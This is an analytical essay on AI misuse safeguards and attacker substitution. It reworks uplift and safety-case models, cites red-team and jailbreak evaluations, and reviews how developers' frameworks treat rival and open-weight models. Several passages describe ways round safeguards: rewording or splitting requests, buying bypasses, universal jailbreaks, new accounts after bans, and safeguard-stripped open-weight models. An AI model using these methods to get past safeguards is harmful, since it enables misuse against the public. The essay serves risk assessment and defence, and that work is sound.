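A substitution rate of zero needs a justification, but that doesn't make 0.5 a better choice. For police patrols, zero may be close to the truth. Basing the rate on cases that share features with the new defence helps somewhat, though another analyst might judge different cases to be similar. The report should therefore give a wide range and name the cases behind it.

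Reporting a break-even rate also means that a borrowed rate can be less precise. The buyer of the alarms only has to believe that fewer than half of the burglars will move to shops, not that they will behave like Italian bank robbers. If even that is too uncertain, the buyer can fit alarms on a few estates first and measure what happens at the shops. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises recording crime in the likely displacement area before a response begins, which here means counting shop burglaries before installing any alarms.

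## Where substitution enters estimates of AI misuse safeguards

An AI developer's misuse safeguards resemble the warehouse alarms because they make one model harder to use for harm and leave every other model unchanged. Developers typically train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, and ban accounts that repeatedly make harmful requests. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could calculate the risk that remains with such safeguards in place. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The calculation supports a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

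The attackers in this calculation are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

### The uplift model step by step

Uplift is the increase in expected harm that an AI system provides. Calculating it takes the following inputs, shown here with invented values:

| Input | Meaning | Example |
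|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | 10 |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | 100 units |
| T | Time an attacker invests in an attempt | 10 weeks for half of them, 30 for the rest |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t weeks without AI | 0.1% per week |
| p_pre(t) | The same with the AI assistant before safeguards | 1% per week |
| Q | Requests per week to the assistant before safeguards | 5 |
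| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | 0.8 weeks per request |

The developer starts with the risk if the assistant did not exist:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of the time invested, so the integral is the average chance of success. Without AI, half the attackers succeed 1 percent of the time and half 3 percent, for an average of 2 percent. The risk is 10 × 100 × 0.02, or 20 units a year. Experts estimate p_pre from tests of the assistant's capabilities. Replacing p_none with p_pre raises the average to 20 percent and the risk to 200 units a year.

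E(r) comes from an experiment. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need, and the developer pays a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Bans would interrupt the work, so the developer instead adds time to a tester's total for each ban they would have received. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

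The developer then uses E(r) to stretch the success curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes r requests still reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) weeks later. In the example, two weeks of work with the assistant involve 10 requests, and evasion adds another 8 weeks. The chance of success is therefore only 2 percent after 10 weeks and 6 percent after 30 weeks. The average is 4 percent, so the risk with safeguards is 40 units. Subtracting the risk without AI gives an uplift of 20 units.

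The printed formula for risk without AI uses p_pre, which must be a misprint, since Clymer and colleagues define p_none for this purpose. As printed, the formula would give an uplift of 40 − 200, or −160 units, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would appear to make the assistant reduce risk. The calculations here use p_none.

### What the calculation holds fixed

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Three rule out substitution: the number of attempts is fixed, attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.

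Fixing *a* assumes that nobody gives up because of the safeguards and that nobody takes up an attack because AI has made it easier. The first assumption makes the remaining risk look too high, which is a cautious error, but the second makes it look too low unless the experts choose a value of *a* that already includes these new attackers.

The developer assumes that attackers will keep making the same requests, which excludes an attacker who drops the requests that the safeguards block best and finds those answers elsewhere. The testers can use the internet and other AI models, as real attackers could, but only to get past the safeguards. The developer scores only what the testers extract from the assistant, so an answer from another model would not count, even if it were just as useful to an attacker.

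Counting only time leaves out other reasons to switch, such as fear of being reported to the police. It also makes an assistant with very good safeguards seem to protect the public by wasting attackers' time. If each request took 3.8 weeks of evasion instead of 0.8, an attacker's chance of success would fall to 0.05 percent per week, half of what it would be without any AI, and the uplift would be −10 units. Some attackers might keep using the assistant anyway, but most would presumably stop.

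Leaving out substitution doesn't necessarily undermine the safety case. Its main claim is that the assistant adds less than a stated amount of risk, and if attackers have another good model anyway, the assistant usually adds less risk than the calculation suggests. But the omission is a serious error in a claim about how much harm the safeguards prevent.

### Evasion after release

The calculation accounts for evasion much better than for substitution. Clymer and colleagues expect far more people to look for weaknesses in the safeguards after release, so they have the red team keep working as long as the assistant is available. Testers may search social media and buy working methods on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

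To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure. Attempts start at random times, and on a chosen day someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. In the example run, risk takes three months to cross the threshold. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for attacks that take only days, and that their model is a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

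The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. A published jailbreak that works on every request would probably attract newcomers and bring back attackers who had moved to other models, so the three-month figure may be too optimistic.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. The models, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts estimate how each factor changes as AI systems solve harder test problems.

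The number of attackers can therefore rise with AI capability, a possibility that Clymer and colleagues exclude by fixing a. In one pair of models, better AI draws more ransomware groups to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the total risk, and no single factor was consistently the main cause. These figures are tentative because nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, while language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

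The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a limitation that matters for substitution. Its models include no covariance between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although one would expect an easier attack to attract more people.

Suppose that safeguards cut an attacker's chance of success from 6 to 2 percent. If 300 attackers all carry on regardless, successes fall from 18 to 6, so the safeguards prevent 12. If 200 of them instead move to another AI model, where they succeed 5 percent of the time, they cause 10 successes there and the remaining 100 cause 2, so the safeguards prevent only 6. Adding the covariance without adding the other model would raise the estimate from 12 to 16, further from the correct figure, because every attacker who left would count as deterred.

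SaferAI's risk models omit safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers could get past those of even the leading AI systems. Murray and colleagues suggest that an analyst could later multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the relevant capabilities. This would work for total risk only if the probability covered every source of those capabilities. Suppose 10 percent of attackers can defeat one model's safeguards and 60 percent can run an equally good model that has none. Then 64 percent have access if the two are independent, or 60 percent if the first group is part of the second. An analyst who multiplied by 10 percent would conclude that the safeguards removed 90 percent of the risk that depends on access, when they removed at most 40 percent.

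The researchers handle changes in attackers' methods by rebuilding the models. They cite Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both encrypt and steal victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. Because of such changes, they expect risk models to be "retired and replaced by new models". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for developers to update risk models with new test results and incidents, and to use the models as evidence in safety cases.

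Regularly rebuilding the risk models is sensible, but it captures a change in attackers' behaviour only after the change appears in the data, and a developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs a forecast. Modelling scenarios separately also makes it easy to miss attackers moving from one to another, and the methodology does not add the scenarios up to a total risk. If safeguards drove criminals from phishing to ransomware, the phishing model would show an improvement, but the ransomware model would show no increase in risk until someone revised its number of attackers.

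### Letting attackers take the best option

A small change to the uplift model allows for substitution. For any amount of time t, let the attacker use whichever option gives the best chance of success:

p(t) = the largest of p_post(t), p_other(t) and p_none(t)

Here p_other is the attacker's success curve when using the best other AI model they can get, including the time to obtain it and set it up. The risk formula stays the same. This extension is an unpublished derivation, and it assumes attackers know roughly how good their options are.

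The developer can then calculate three quantities that the original model doesn't distinguish:

- The safeguards' net benefit is the risk if this model had no safeguards, minus the risk with them.
- The uplift attributable to this model is the risk with the safeguarded model available, minus the risk if it did not exist.
- Total risk is what remains with the safeguarded model, the other model and unaided attacks all available.

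In the example, the static estimate of the safeguards' benefit is 200 − 40 = 160 units. The table shows what happens as the other model improves.

| Chance of success per week with the other model | Safeguards' net benefit | Uplift from this model | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other model | 160 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.15% | 160 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9% | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 200 |

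In the third row, attackers do better with the other model (0.5 percent per week) than with the safeguarded one (0.2 percent), so they all switch. Total risk is 100 units, the same as if the safeguarded model did not exist, so that model adds no risk. Without safeguards, it would have raised the total to 200, so the safeguards still prevent 100 units.

A good substitute therefore makes both the net benefit and the uplift small while total risk stays high. The developer in the last row could truthfully report zero uplift, even though its safeguards would be achieving nothing and the public would face five times the risk in the first row. A regulator who sees only the uplift figure can't tell whether it is zero because the developer's safeguards are strong or because someone else's are weak.

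Whether the last row supports dropping safeguards depends on what other developers do. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models. Total risk is 200 units if neither or only one has safeguards, and 40 if both do. The first developer to add safeguards gets no measurable benefit, while the second appears to prevent all 160 units, so a net benefit of zero may mean only that the other developer hasn't added safeguards yet.

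Attackers also differ in what they can use. If 40 percent of them can use the other model at 0.9 percent per week and the rest can't, total risk is 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 40, or 96 units, and the safeguards' net benefit is 104. In the net-effect formula, d is 0.4 and q is zero.

Assuming that attackers use only the best single model can underestimate them, because they might use different models for different parts of the work. A combination could do better than either model alone. The safeguarded model could then add some risk even if the other model were better overall, and a safety case that left out the substitute would no longer be cautious.

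The extension also leaves out surveillance. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer reports the most serious cases to the police. An attacker who switches to an unmonitored model avoids the only monitoring that might have detected the attempt. If reports stop enough attacks, pushing attackers away could do more harm than good.

### How good the substitutes are

The most obvious substitutes are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

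Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a newer estimate, from October 2026, on its page *Open-weight models*. It puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. This is at the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so comparing their estimates doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

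Open-weight models seem to lag less in general ability. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its main index, which combines many tests. An earlier estimate was three months.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The analysis also describes a possible error in the other direction, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a host that serves a degraded version would make the gap look larger than it is.

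A lag in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart tested how far several models could get in exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and set a record for open-weight models, but it was far behind the leading American models and couldn't manage the hardest levels.

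An analyst might use the open-weight lag as the adaptation lag τ, but three differences could make this misleading:

- If an attack needs only abilities that open-weight models already have, the substitute exists on the day the safeguards start. The lag matters only for attacks that need something new.
- A rival closed model with weaker safeguards could be available sooner than an open-weight one.
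- Attackers need time to notice a new model and learn to use it, so they may switch some months after its release.

The lag may also keep safeguards on closed models useful. Suppose a new closed model makes a certain attack feasible in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. The safeguards have delayed the attack by six months, giving defenders time to fix the weaknesses it would exploit. The developer's next model may make another attack feasible, and its safeguards can delay that one too. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

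None of these estimates provides p_other. They compare test scores, whereas the uplift model uses an attacker's chance of success after a given number of weeks. Experts would have to convert the scores into probabilities, as SaferAI's experts did for its cyber scenarios.

### What makes switching harder

Hardware is unlikely to stop someone with up to $30,000, the budget in Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice, from using the best open-weight models. These models need more computing power than most people own, but an attacker can rent access from a hosting company, and some of these companies promise not to keep users' data. The Decoder reports that the open-weight models in AISI's comparison are much cheaper to run than closed ones.

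Removing an open-weight model's own safeguards takes some skill, but attackers who lack it can download a modified copy that someone else has shared. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Sometimes no modification is necessary, since Kimi K3 helped the government testers with offensive cyber tasks without refusing.

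Quality is probably the largest obstacle to substitution, though how much it matters depends on the attack. A criminal who wants convincing phishing emails may lose little by using a model that is six months behind. Someone trying to exploit a difficult browser vulnerability may need one of the best closed models.

The type of harm also matters, because some developers remove dangerous material from their training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, although it didn't work for one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Filtering may be less suitable for cyber attacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The same open-weight model could therefore be a better substitute for hacking than for biology, so a developer should estimate p_other separately for each kind of harm.

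Regulators could restrict the substitute chemical that cocaine producers used, but nobody can reliably withdraw a substitute AI model once people have downloaded its weights. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after tests showed that it flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

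### Whether malicious users switch

The clearest evidence that malicious users choose models without safeguards comes from image generation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models had been adapted specifically for malicious tasks.

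This shows that the substitutes exist and that people use them for serious crimes, but it doesn't give a value for d. Some of these users may have tried a closed model first and switched when it refused, while others may never have considered one. Only the first group substituted. Safeguards on closed models don't affect the second group, and an analyst who counted that group's attempts as attempts at the safeguarded model would overstate even the static benefit.

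Measuring d would require following the same people from one model to another, which is as difficult here as it was for booters' customers. A developer can see that a banned account is inactive, but not whether its owner gave up, opened a new account or downloaded another model. Two developers who compared records of banned users could detect some moves between their products, but not a move to an open-weight model that the user runs at home.

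Low rates of switching today would also be weak evidence about future rates, because attackers have little reason to leave a model whose safeguards they can evade. According to Bengio and colleagues, sophisticated attackers in 2025 tests could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. In the best-option formula, attackers stay with the safeguarded model while p_post is higher than p_other. As developers improve their safeguards, p_post falls and more attackers switch. A developer who measures d while safeguards are weak and then applies it to much stronger ones will overstate how much harm the improvement prevents.

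## How an assurance argument can discount a safeguard's measured effect

A developer's tests show how much harder its safeguards make it to misuse one model. To turn that result into a claim about harm prevented, the developer has to allow for attackers who go elsewhere. It can do so in six steps:

1. State which quantity the argument claims.
2. List the adaptations that the test already allowed.
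3. Discount only for the adaptations that remain.
4. Apply the adaptation lag.
5. Carry the uncertainty through to the result.
6. Set a date on which the claim expires.

This procedure is a proposal built from the formulas for net effect and lag, not a published standard. The following example is illustrative and all its numbers are invented. Attackers make 10 attempts a year, and their chance of success depends on what they use:

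| What the attacker uses | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| The developer's model without safeguards | 0.10 |
| The developer's model with safeguards | 0.02 |
| Another developer's model | 0.06 |
| No AI | 0.01 |

The static estimate of the safeguards' benefit is 10 × (0.10 − 0.02), or 0.8 successful attacks prevented a year.

### What the developer is claiming

Clymer and colleagues word the main claim of their example safety case in two ways: the assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level", or it "does not increase risks" above a threshold. The second wording fits their uplift model better, because the model calculates an increase. The claim that needs a discount is about how much harm the safeguards prevent, and neither wording covers that.

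The table shows how far apart the possible claims are. It assumes that attackers pick the best option they can get.

| Who can use the other model | Safeguards' net benefit | Uplift from this model | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Half of attackers | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| All attackers | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the last row, every attacker switches to the alternative because it gives a 0.06 chance of success, compared with 0.02 for the safeguarded model. The safeguards then prevent 0.4 successful attacks a year, half the static estimate. Total risk is 0.6 successful attacks a year, even though the uplift is zero. The developer would get 0.2 from tests of its own model. If a safety case doesn't specify which of these quantities it estimates, readers can assume whichever one they had in mind.

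### Adaptations that the test already allowed

The 0.02 comes from testers who were trying to get past the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' design, testers can take the harmful requests in any order and type whatever they like, so the result covers an attacker who rewords a request or splits it into innocent-looking questions. Experts also adjust the results of the separate test of bans to account for methods that testers could not legally try.

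Suppose attackers succeed 10 percent of the time without safeguards. With safeguards, they succeed 0.5 percent of the time if they make no effort to evade them and 2 percent if they do, so the benefit after evasion is 8 percentage points per attempt. An analyst then takes another 20 percent off this benefit because "attackers will find ways round". That leaves 6.4 points, which implies that attackers succeed 3.6 percent of the time with the safeguarded model. But the 2 percent already included evasion, so the analyst has counted it twice.

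In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose giving the red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Testers might know exactly how the safeguards work, or face a version with looser settings. Discounting the safeguard's measured effect again for attackers' persistence would count that effort twice. The advantages may still be too small, since nobody knows how many months of work full knowledge of the safeguards would save an attacker. A developer who suspects this should make the test harder and measure again. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating red-team results to overall risk needs more research.

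A list like this one, adapted to the actual test, keeps the two kinds of adaptation apart:

| Adaptation | Did the test allow it? | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, splitting or reordering requests | Yes | Nothing more |
| Buying a known bypass | Yes, if testers had the money and permission | Nothing more |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Yes, in a separate test | Nothing more |
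| Using a bypass that nobody has found yet | Only through continued testing | Retests when one appears |
| Doing the whole task with another model | No | Discounts |
| Doing part of the task with another model | No | Lets testers combine models, or estimates the effect separately |
| Giving up | No | Raises the net benefit |
| Taking up attacks because AI has made them easier | No | Raises the number of attempts |

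Evasion and substitution also interact, so an analyst can't multiply a discount for one by a discount for the other. Suppose someone publishes a bypass that raises success with the safeguarded model from 0.02 to 0.05. The static benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.5, which is 62.5 percent of its earlier value. Multiplying 0.5 by the 50 percent left after substitution gives a net benefit of 0.25. The correct figure is still 0.4, because every attacker had already switched to the other model, where the success rate of 0.06 is still higher. The analyst should update the success rates and recalculate the attackers' choices.

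### Lag, uncertainty and expiry

Now suppose the other model doesn't exist yet and arrives after five months, and that all attackers switch to it immediately. The safeguards prevent attacks at a rate of 0.8 a year for five months and 0.4 a year for the remaining seven:

0.8 × 5/12 + 0.4 × 7/12 = 0.57

This is 71 percent of the first year's static benefit. In the second year the share is 50 percent.

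Using an average arrival date can overstate the retained share for the first year. If the other model is equally likely to arrive after 3 or 15 months, the average is 9 months, which would give a retained share of 87.5 percent. But the share is 62.5 percent in the early case and 100 percent in the late one, for an average of about 81 percent. The estimates differ because a delay beyond 12 months raises the average arrival date but not the first-year share.

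The other model's quality is uncertain as well. The table gives the net benefit per year once it is available:

| Chance of success with the other model | Half of attackers switch | All attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 |

A better model would probably attract more attackers, so the most likely combinations run from the top left to the bottom right. The developer should report that whole range, from 0.7 to 0, with 0.4 or 0.6 as a central case.

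An expiry date limits how far ahead the developer has to forecast. For cyber attacks, AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months suggests an expiry date four months after release. Such a claim needs no discount for a model that arrives in the fifth month, but it covers only a third of the year. If a good substitute already exists on release day, the discount applies from the start and a short expiry date doesn't help. Bengio and colleagues note in their survey that safeguards vary in effectiveness over time and between applications, which is a reason to set a date even when no substitute is in sight.

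### What to add to the safety case

A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims, each with evidence. Clymer and colleagues' example argues, among other things, that the assistant can't raise risk appreciably by any other route, that the safeguard tests are conservative, and that the developer will correct problems within a month. An argument about harm prevented needs further sub-claims about what attackers do when the safeguards stop them:

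| Added sub-claim | Evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of alternatives includes the best one attackers can get | A survey of open-weight and closed models, checked by experts on the attackers | A new open-weight release; a rival weakening its safeguards |
| Success with the best alternative is at most 0.06 | The same harmful requests, put to that model after testers have removed or evaded its safeguards | A new version, better tools or a much lower price |
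| Using two models together is no better than using the better one alone | A red team that may use both for the task itself | A working method that combines them |
| At most half of attackers switch | Expert estimates based on reference cases, and records of what banned users do next | Observed switching above that share |
| The discount leaves out every adaptation in the safeguard test | The test's written rules | A new bypass, or a change in the rules |
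| The alternative won't arrive before the expiry date | Measured lags and announced releases | An earlier release |

To compare success rates, the same graders should score both models' answers on the same scale. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models, and reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. A closed-model developer likewise needs to compare its model with the open-weight models attackers could use instead.

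Under that framework, a developer should also retest the affected parts of its own model after introducing new training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or agent abilities, or after changing how it releases the model. A claim about substitution requires similar monitoring of other developers' models. An open-weight model can become a much better substitute when someone gives it good hacking tools, even if its weights stay the same.

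The developer's options after reopening the case depend on the event. The developer can often patch a bypass within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow. An open-weight release is permanent, so the developer has to lower its claim or look for protection that doesn't depend on which model the attacker uses. Clymer and colleagues mention one kind, making society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

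In the example, suppose all attackers have switched away from the safeguarded model. Better infrastructure that cuts every attacker's chance of success by a quarter would then reduce total risk from 0.6 to 0.45. Spending the same money to lower the chance of success with the safeguarded model from 0.02 to 0.01 would not reduce total risk, because no attacker is using that model.

### How developers' frameworks treat other models

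In frontier safety frameworks, AI developers set out when a model's capabilities require stronger safeguards. Most frameworks consider what attackers could do without the model, but they use different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, distinguishes measuring risk against a fixed historical baseline, such as the risk in 2023, from measuring the marginal risk a model adds to what is already available.

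A baseline that moves with the best option available and a fixed baseline each have a serious weakness. Suppose attackers succeed 1 percent of the time without AI, and each developer may release a model that adds up to 2 percentage points to the best option available. Five releases in a row could raise the success rate to 3, 5, 7, 9 and then 11 percent without any developer breaking the rule. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline of 1 percent would have stopped the second release. But it would also stop a developer from releasing a model that gives attackers a 4 percent success rate when they already have one that gives them 6 percent, which might hurt the developer a great deal and protect hardly anyone.

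The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. In the worked example, the safeguarded model adds 0.01 to an attacker's chance of success on a pre-AI baseline and nothing on a post-AI baseline that includes the other model. Either number is of little use in a risk report that doesn't state the baseline.

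Some frameworks also let a developer take account of other developers' conduct. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examined the 13 frameworks published by October 2025 and found that at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table combines this analysis with the Forum's and adds later changes.

| Developer | Treatment of other models in 2025 | Later change |
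|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline before safeguards; might require weaker safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones | A separate appendix on competitors since February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, under several conditions | A rewrite of the framework under way in August 2026 |
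| Google DeepMind | In February, adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones | Dropped that line in September 2025, but may still adjust security if similar public models have less |
| Meta | Critical risk only if a threat scenario would not occur without this particular model | Now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" |
| Microsoft | Counts uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models | |
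| Amazon | Counts uplift beyond other public research and existing tools | |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. It has to confirm rigorously that the other developer has acted this way, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI also considers alternatives when deciding which risks to track. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk should be "net new", as well as plausible, measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework and that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023.

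Under Meta's earlier test, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read literally, that test would exclude almost every model once a rival had released something similar. The test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* is now whether a model contributes substantially. A model that raises attackers' chance of success from 0.06 to 0.10 could plausibly do so, even though some attacks would succeed without it.

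Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and moves the provisions on competitors into an appendix. Both parts remain in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the February change, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. GovAI, the research centre where Williams and colleagues work, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

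Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as letting a developer compare its model with open models when deciding how well to secure it. It is less clear whether the developer may use that comparison to justify weaker safeguards against harmful use.

Under the quoted clauses, a developer considers other models when deciding how strong its safeguards must be, but none of the clauses discounts a claim about how much harm those safeguards prevent. This omission matters more now that developers are adopting safety cases, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) lists among OpenAI's new processes.

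The comparison can also go wrong when the other model has safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter measures for open-weight releases well below the closed frontier. In the example, an open-weight model at 0.06 is clearly weaker than the closed model without its safeguards, at 0.10. But the safeguards hold attackers who use the closed model to 0.02, so releasing the open-weight model would triple total risk from 0.2 to 0.6. The baseline should therefore be what attackers can get from a closed model with its safeguards in place.

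### The objection that the rates are guesses

Testers can measure 0.02 very accurately and still learn nothing about attackers who have switched. The discount is meant to account for those attackers. A developer can rarely observe how many there are, so critics may say that the discount replaces a measured number with an invented one, but the measured number leaves them out entirely.

The developer can also give a range instead of guessing what share of attackers will switch. If the other model gives a success rate of 0.06, the net benefit is between 0.4 if everyone switches and 0.8 if nobody does, as long as nobody moves to something more harmful. The other model's quality is often the larger uncertainty. If everyone switches, the benefit is 0.6 at a success rate of 0.04 and zero at 0.10. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the other model, at least if it has open weights.

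A rival's closed model is harder to assess. Williams and colleagues warn that public reports may exaggerate its abilities and that the rival may keep some safeguards secret. Either would make the model look like a better substitute than it is. A developer might then discount its own safeguards' measured effect too heavily, or wrongly decide that they are no longer worth keeping.

For anything that still rests on judgement, Touzet and colleagues recommend interviewing experts in a structured way, checking how accurate those experts have been, and stating the uncertainty explicitly. These steps let a reader see which guess the conclusion depends on, though they don't turn that guess into a measurement.

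### The objection that discounting discourages safeguards

A developer that believed its safeguards prevented 0.8 attacks a year has less reason to pay for them if it is told they prevent 0.4. The calculation can even seem to justify weaker safeguards. If every attacker can switch to another model with a success rate of 0.06, safeguards that limit the success rate to 0.06 prevent as many attacks as safeguards that limit it to 0.02.

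That conclusion depends on every attacker switching. If only half can use the other model, weakening the safeguards to 0.06 raises total risk from 0.4 to 0.6. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for total misuse risk to stay the same after a developer matches a competitor's weaker safeguards. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker might use a famous model without knowing that an obscure one is more helpful, or find an open-weight model too difficult to set up.

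The argument doesn't apply to harm that nobody intends. Someone who receives bad health advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it and won't go to another chatbot to get it. Williams and colleagues point out that such accidents increase with the number of people exposed, so a second careless developer adds to the total.

A developer can leave the discount out when it decides how strong its safeguards must be, and instead require that its own model add little risk above a fixed baseline, whatever other developers do. It can still use the discounted figure to tell the public how much harm it has prevented, or to choose between better safeguards and better infrastructure. The fixed requirement puts the developer at a disadvantage if competitors are less careful, and the frameworks' clauses on competitors suggest that some developers will accept only a limited disadvantage.

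### The objection that "others will supply it" excuses everyone

If each developer may point to the others, nobody has to act. Take the earlier case of two developers, A and B, with equally capable models, where one developer's safeguards alone gain nothing if all attackers switch. If safeguards cut the chance of success with either model from 0.10 to 0.02, attackers' chance of success per attempt is:

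| | B has no safeguards | B has safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has no safeguards | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A has safeguards | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Together, the two sets of safeguards lower the probability that an attempt succeeds by 0.08, which prevents 0.8 successful attacks a year. Each developer can truthfully say that its own safeguards would be pointless while the other has none, but if both omit their safeguards for this reason, the public loses all of that protection.

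The developers' individual effects don't add up to their joint effect here. If neither set of safeguards is in place, adding one has no effect. If both are in place, removing either one eliminates the full effect of 0.08, so the two contributions appear to total 0.16. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each developer's contribution over every order in which they could act, which gives 0.04 each. It is a way to share credit fairly and doesn't predict what happens if only one developer acts.

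Suppose safeguards cost each developer the equivalent of 0.03 per attempt, and each cares about public harm as much as its own costs. If B has safeguards, A should add them, because the 0.08 benefit exceeds the 0.03 cost. If B has none, A would bear the cost without reducing harm. The developers could therefore settle on both having safeguards or neither having them, and they can move from neither to both only if they act together or a regulator requires it. If both have safeguards and one drops them, the other has reason to do the same, which is the "race to the bottom" that Williams and colleagues fear.

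Real attackers won't all switch, which gives the first developer some reason to act alone. If half of attackers start with each model and half of each group can't switch, A's safeguards alone stop some attacks by the quarter of attackers who must use A. The gain is 0.25 × 0.08, or 0.02 per attempt. B's safeguards would then add the other 0.06.

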